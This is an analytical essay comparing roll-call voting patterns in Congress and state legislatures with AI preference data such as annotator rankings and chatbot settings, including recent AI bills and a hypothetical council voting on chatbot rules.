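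Rankings don't show how much more people value one level than another, so the experiment should also include a few choices with a coin toss. For a quick question, Jonas could choose between the middle length and an even chance of the shortest or the longest. With the first set of values, he would take the coin toss, because it is worth 5 on average and the middle is worth 2. With squared losses, he would take the middle, because its loss is 4 and the average loss from the coin toss is 8. If people consistently prefer the middle in such choices, their preferences are more likely to be concave, and a single setting for all tasks is less likely to produce two peaks.

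Finally, participants should rank the same answers again some weeks later. Careless ranking can create a false valley, in which a middle level ranks below both its neighbors, as the inconsistent PRISM ratings suggest. If the same valley appears in both of a person's rankings, carelessness is a less plausible explanation. For warmth, participants should also use each level for several days before the second ranking, because much of warmth's early advantage had disappeared after 20 conversations.

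## Whether the legislative pattern carries over to AI behavior

One left-right dimension predicts most votes in Congress, but disputes over AI behavior may not be as simple, because people choose between chatbot replies under very different conditions. Members of Congress belong to parties that combine unrelated issues into one program. Party leaders decide which questions reach a vote. Members then vote yes or no on the same written proposals, in public, knowing that a rival may bring up their votes at the next election.

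### What Congress has and chatbot users lack

These conditions may matter, because one line doesn't organize people's opinions equally well in every setting. Even in surveys, where party leaders don't choose the questions, ideology explained 55% of the variation among state legislators but only 15% among citizens. The gap probably comes from something about politicians or their jobs.

Parties are one likely cause of the legislative pattern. Legislators who want a party's support have a reason to adopt its positions even on issues they care little about, which is how opinions on taxes and abortion come to go together. Chatbot users have no similar set of positions to adopt. Neither party has a position on whether a chatbot should state an ibuprofen dose, so Ana's opinion on that isn't tied by party to her opinion on jokes or long recipes.

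Politicians also have to defend their records. Coppock and Green's experiments suggested that elites hold consistent positions partly because they expect criticism for inconsistent ones. Annotators are usually anonymous, and their choices rarely affect them.

The yes-or-no format carries over better, since much AI preference data consists of choices between two replies. But members of Congress all vote on the same proposals, so an analyst can compare any two of them on hundreds of shared questions. In PRISM, each prompt had only one annotator, so no two annotators judged the same prompt. The analyst has to rely on a language model's vectors to connect one person's prompts to another's.

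Congress also votes on a limited list of proposals, while the possible prompts and replies are practically endless. The number of dimensions depends on the questions, so the same annotators could appear to have no stable differences on Community Alignment's milder prompts but strong ones on OpenAI's more contested prompts.

Agenda control has the closest parallel in AI. A company can hide disagreement by offering annotators similar replies, much as a Speaker can by choosing what comes to a vote. But the Speaker's choices result in mostly party-line votes, which fit a single dimension well, while annotators comparing near-identical replies may pick at random. To make disagreement look one-dimensional, a company would have to write replies that differ along one dimension, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did when they wrote answers between two poles.

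### The nine cases compared

| Evidence | Who chose | Among what | Could dimensions be counted? | Could single-peakedness be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-call votes | Members of Congress | Yes or no | Yes, and one predicts most votes | No |
| Policy surveys | Citizens | Fixed answers | Yes, and one explains little | No, favorites only |
| Ranked ballots and deliberative polls | Voters and discussion participants | Three or more ranked options | Only roughly | Yes, and large groups almost never pass exactly |
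| Polls about AI | American adults | Fixed answers | Not from published percentages | No |
| Five-country survey | Adults in five countries | Four written answers | No, researchers chose them in advance | No, favorites only |
| Annotator models | Annotators | Two to four model replies | Yes, but personal differences barely improved predictions | No, too few shared replies or favorites only |
| Public consultations | Members of the public | Statements, or four ranked replies | Yes, though Polis always draws two | Yes, with OpenAI's rankings |
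| Chatbot Arena | Website users | Two model replies | No, votes are pooled | No, pooling can create or hide cycles |
| Adjustable settings | Study participants | Levels of warmth, length or caution | No, researchers chose the scale | Not from published averages |

The evidence on dimensions is strongest for Congress, where single-peakedness can't be tested. Ranked ballots allow that test but provide weaker evidence on dimensions. Among the datasets on AI behavior, OpenAI's rankings come closest to supporting tests of both.

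### Votes in Congress on AI

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99-1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The only dissenter was the Republican Thom Tillis (Insurance Journal, 2025). NOMINATE would exclude this vote because the losing side cast less than 2.5% of the votes.

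Also, not all 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium sincerely opposed it. Ted Cruz had championed it but voted to remove it, MeriTalk reported. Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the amendment, had earlier agreed with Cruz on a weaker moratorium and then abandoned the deal, according to Axios (2025). A year later, most Republicans favored preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state AI laws, and Democrats did not, The Record reported. The parties could therefore disagree about the underlying question even though their senators voted almost unanimously.

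The Senate record on the moratorium could easily have shown an even split. If the moratorium had stayed in the budget bill without a separate vote, the only record of senators' positions on it would have been their vote on the whole package. Without the moratorium, the bill passed the Senate 51-50 and the House 218-214, with every House Democrat and two Republicans against it, according to Inside Privacy.

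Later votes varied just as much:

| Measure | Vote | Losing side | Enters the standard models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the moratorium, Senate, July 2025 | 99-1 | 1.0% | No |
| First version of the KIDS Act, House committee, March 2026 | 28-24 | 46.2% | No, committee vote |
| Compromise version of the KIDS Act, House, June 2026 | 267-117 | 30.5% | Yes |
| Data center costs, House, September 2026 | 417-3 | 0.7% | No |

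The KIDS Act is a package of rules on children's online safety. According to the summary in Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 588* (2026), it would require chatbots to disclose certain information to minors, so members were, unusually, voting partly on how an AI system should behave. But it would also restrict access to sexual material and require parental controls on social media and video games, so a member could have voted for the bill without supporting the chatbot rule.

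The committee vote followed party lines. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) explains that all Democrats opposed the first version, partly because of its preemption language. Politico reported that the compromise let states pass stricter protections and did not preempt state AI laws. Since Republicans held about 220 seats, at least 45 or so Democrats must have voted for the compromise. The party split in committee therefore seems to have been more about state power than about what chatbots should tell children.

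House procedure also helps explain the cross-party majority. Leaders brought up the compromise under a rule that requires support from two-thirds of those voting, and it got 69.5%. No bill can pass under this rule if nearly all of one party opposes it, so leaders have little reason to use the rule for partisan bills.

The opponents came from both parties. According to Legis1, some Democrats supported the core of the bill but feared that the Trump administration would use it to push for broader preemption, while some Republicans objected to federal interference with state authority. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, voted no but praised parts of the bill (*Rep. Roy Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026). The vote total alone doesn't show whether most opponents were at the two ends of the left-right scale. If they were, a single cut point would put one group on the wrong side, as it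 did with Ocasio-Cortez and her allies.

The near-unanimous data center bill would only require state regulators to consider rules under which data centers pay some of the costs of new power generation (Santaliz, 2026, *House votes to curb AI data center costs*). The House had not yet taken up harder questions. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, including one that would require developers to report incidents and accept outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House then left until after the midterm elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*).

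Votes on some unresolved questions might divide both parties. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. A commission of House Democrats rejected it, and the Republican majority leader, Steve Scalise, preferred to wait for a bill from another Republican. Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in major AI companies, and Donald Trump said he would discuss government stakes with the companies. A vote on which Sanders and Trump agreed would be hard to place on a left-right scale.

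### Votes in state legislatures

State legislatures began voting on AI earlier. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 final votes from 2019 to 2022, in which legislators made more than 1,700 individual choices. Party unity on AI bills was low at first but rose faster than on other subjects, and by 2022 it was above the average for all roll calls.

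That is fast, but it is based on about eight votes a year. The formula printed in the paper is also a problem, because it compares how united each party is without checking whether the parties are on opposite sides. It gives a score of zero both to a unanimous vote and to one in which every Democrat opposes every Republican. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the increase means only that the parties had come to differ more in how united they were.

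The paper's analysis of individual votes doesn't depend on this formula. On bills that protected consumers from AI, Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes, and conservative legislators were less likely to support them even after accounting for party. Neither party nor ideology clearly predicted votes on other AI bills, most of which promoted economic development.

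Even the partisan result is compatible with broad agreement. In the model, Democrats had a 99.8% chance of supporting a consumer-protection bill and Republicans had an 84% chance. If every bill had matched these averages, the best guess for every legislator would have been yes. The proportional reduction in error from knowing their party would then have been zero, despite the clear difference between the parties.

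### How AI becomes a party issue

The average hides large differences between bills. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, traced four state laws through hearings and votes:

- In Idaho in 2019, a Republican's bill originally required that software for assessing defendants before trial be free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem. After amendments reduced the bill to a demand for transparency, it passed unanimously.
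- In Illinois in 2019, both parties supported a bill under which employers had to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and a small group of Republicans voted against it.
- In Colorado in 2021, a bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms set insurance companies against civil rights and consumer groups. It passed on a party-line vote.
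- In Colorado in 2022, restrictions on facial recognition in schools and policing won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

In these cases, AI became partisan when legislators connected it to an issue the parties already disagreed on, especially racial discrimination or the burden of regulation on business. Jacobson and colleagues also describe sponsors who avoided this by presenting AI as a new problem. Business interests don't always lead Republicans to oppose regulation. The Idaho bill had help from the bail industry, which stood to lose business if courts used the software to release more defendants.

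(The four cases are all bills that became law. Partisan fights may have killed others, so they can't show how common party-line disputes over AI were.)

Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and found a similar pattern. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. On autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%. But the parties were only five points apart on personalized recommendations and three on self-driving cars.

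The survey is also the only one of these sources that directly measures how many dimensions American opinion on AI has. A principal component analysis covered 12 items, including party membership, for the 91 legislators with complete answers. The main component ran from support for innovation to support for ethics and regulation. It accounted for 53.9% of the variation and had little to do with party. A second component, which reflected party, accounted for another 21%.

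With 12 unrelated items and a sample this small, the main component would explain only about 14% of the variance by chance, so the legislators' answers clearly had structure, though only about 2% of those invited took part. Some of that structure probably arose because several questions asked much the same thing in different words, such as whether regulation would stifle innovation and whether it was too soon to regulate. Many of the questions came from an earlier survey of the public, so researchers could run the same analysis on both groups. If the public's answers had a much weaker main component, similar wording could not fully explain the structure in the legislators' answers.

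Legislators' disagreement over AI may thus have had a main dimension before the parties took clear sides. If the parties now adopt opposite positions on regulation, the two components could merge, as civil rights and economic policy did in Congress.

It is hard to predict how long this would take. Civil rights remained a separate dimension in Congress for about three decades, while Illinois went from agreement to the first signs of party opposition in two years. But Colorado's votes became less partisan between 2021 and 2022, because the second bill raised a different issue. Laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, have also spread from Democratic-controlled to Republican-controlled states. Two Democratic-controlled states enacted such laws in 2025, and six Democratic-controlled and eight Republican-controlled states enacted these or similar laws in 2026 (Tech Policy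 Press, 2026). Brookings found that Democratic-leaning states still lead on AI legislation overall, so the parties may differ more in how much they legislate than in what they want from chatbots.

If AI behavior becomes partisan in the same way, it will probably do so one subject at a time. The parties already disagree about abortion, so a chatbot's answers about abortion pills could quickly become partisan, while its answers about ibuprofen probably would not. A single dimension might then describe disagreement over political prompts well but be useless for most of what people ask.

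### A council that votes on rules for chatbots

The legislative pattern is much more likely to carry over if people vote on written rules instead of individual replies. Suppose a company sets up a council of 100 members to decide on rules for its chatbot. The council disagrees about two unrelated issues, and a quarter of the members hold each combination of views:

| | Wants political neutrality | Wants stated opinions |
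|---|---|---|
| Wants caution | 25 | 25 |
| Wants full answers | 25 | 25 |

Every vote splits the council 50-50. If half of the votes are about caution and half are about neutrality, the best one-dimensional model predicts 87.5% of individual votes correctly, for an APRE of 0.75. It predicts every vote on caution correctly but puts one group of 25 on the wrong side of every vote on neutrality. If the chair schedules nine votes on caution for each vote on neutrality, accuracy rises to 97.5% and the APRE to 0.95. One dimension now fits the council better than it fits Congress, although the members still hold the same two-dimensional opinions.

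Factions could remove the second dimension from the votes. Members who needed the support of a cautious or a permissive faction to keep their seats would have a reason to vote with it on neutrality as well.

A council without these pressures might vote quite differently. Participants in Anthropic's consultation also voted on written statements, but they had no leaders to follow or seats to protect, and they agreed on most of the statements. If a company chose its council by lot, kept the ballots secret and let each member serve only once, the members would have little reason to bundle unrelated issues, and the results would probably resemble those of a deliberative poll more than those of Congress.
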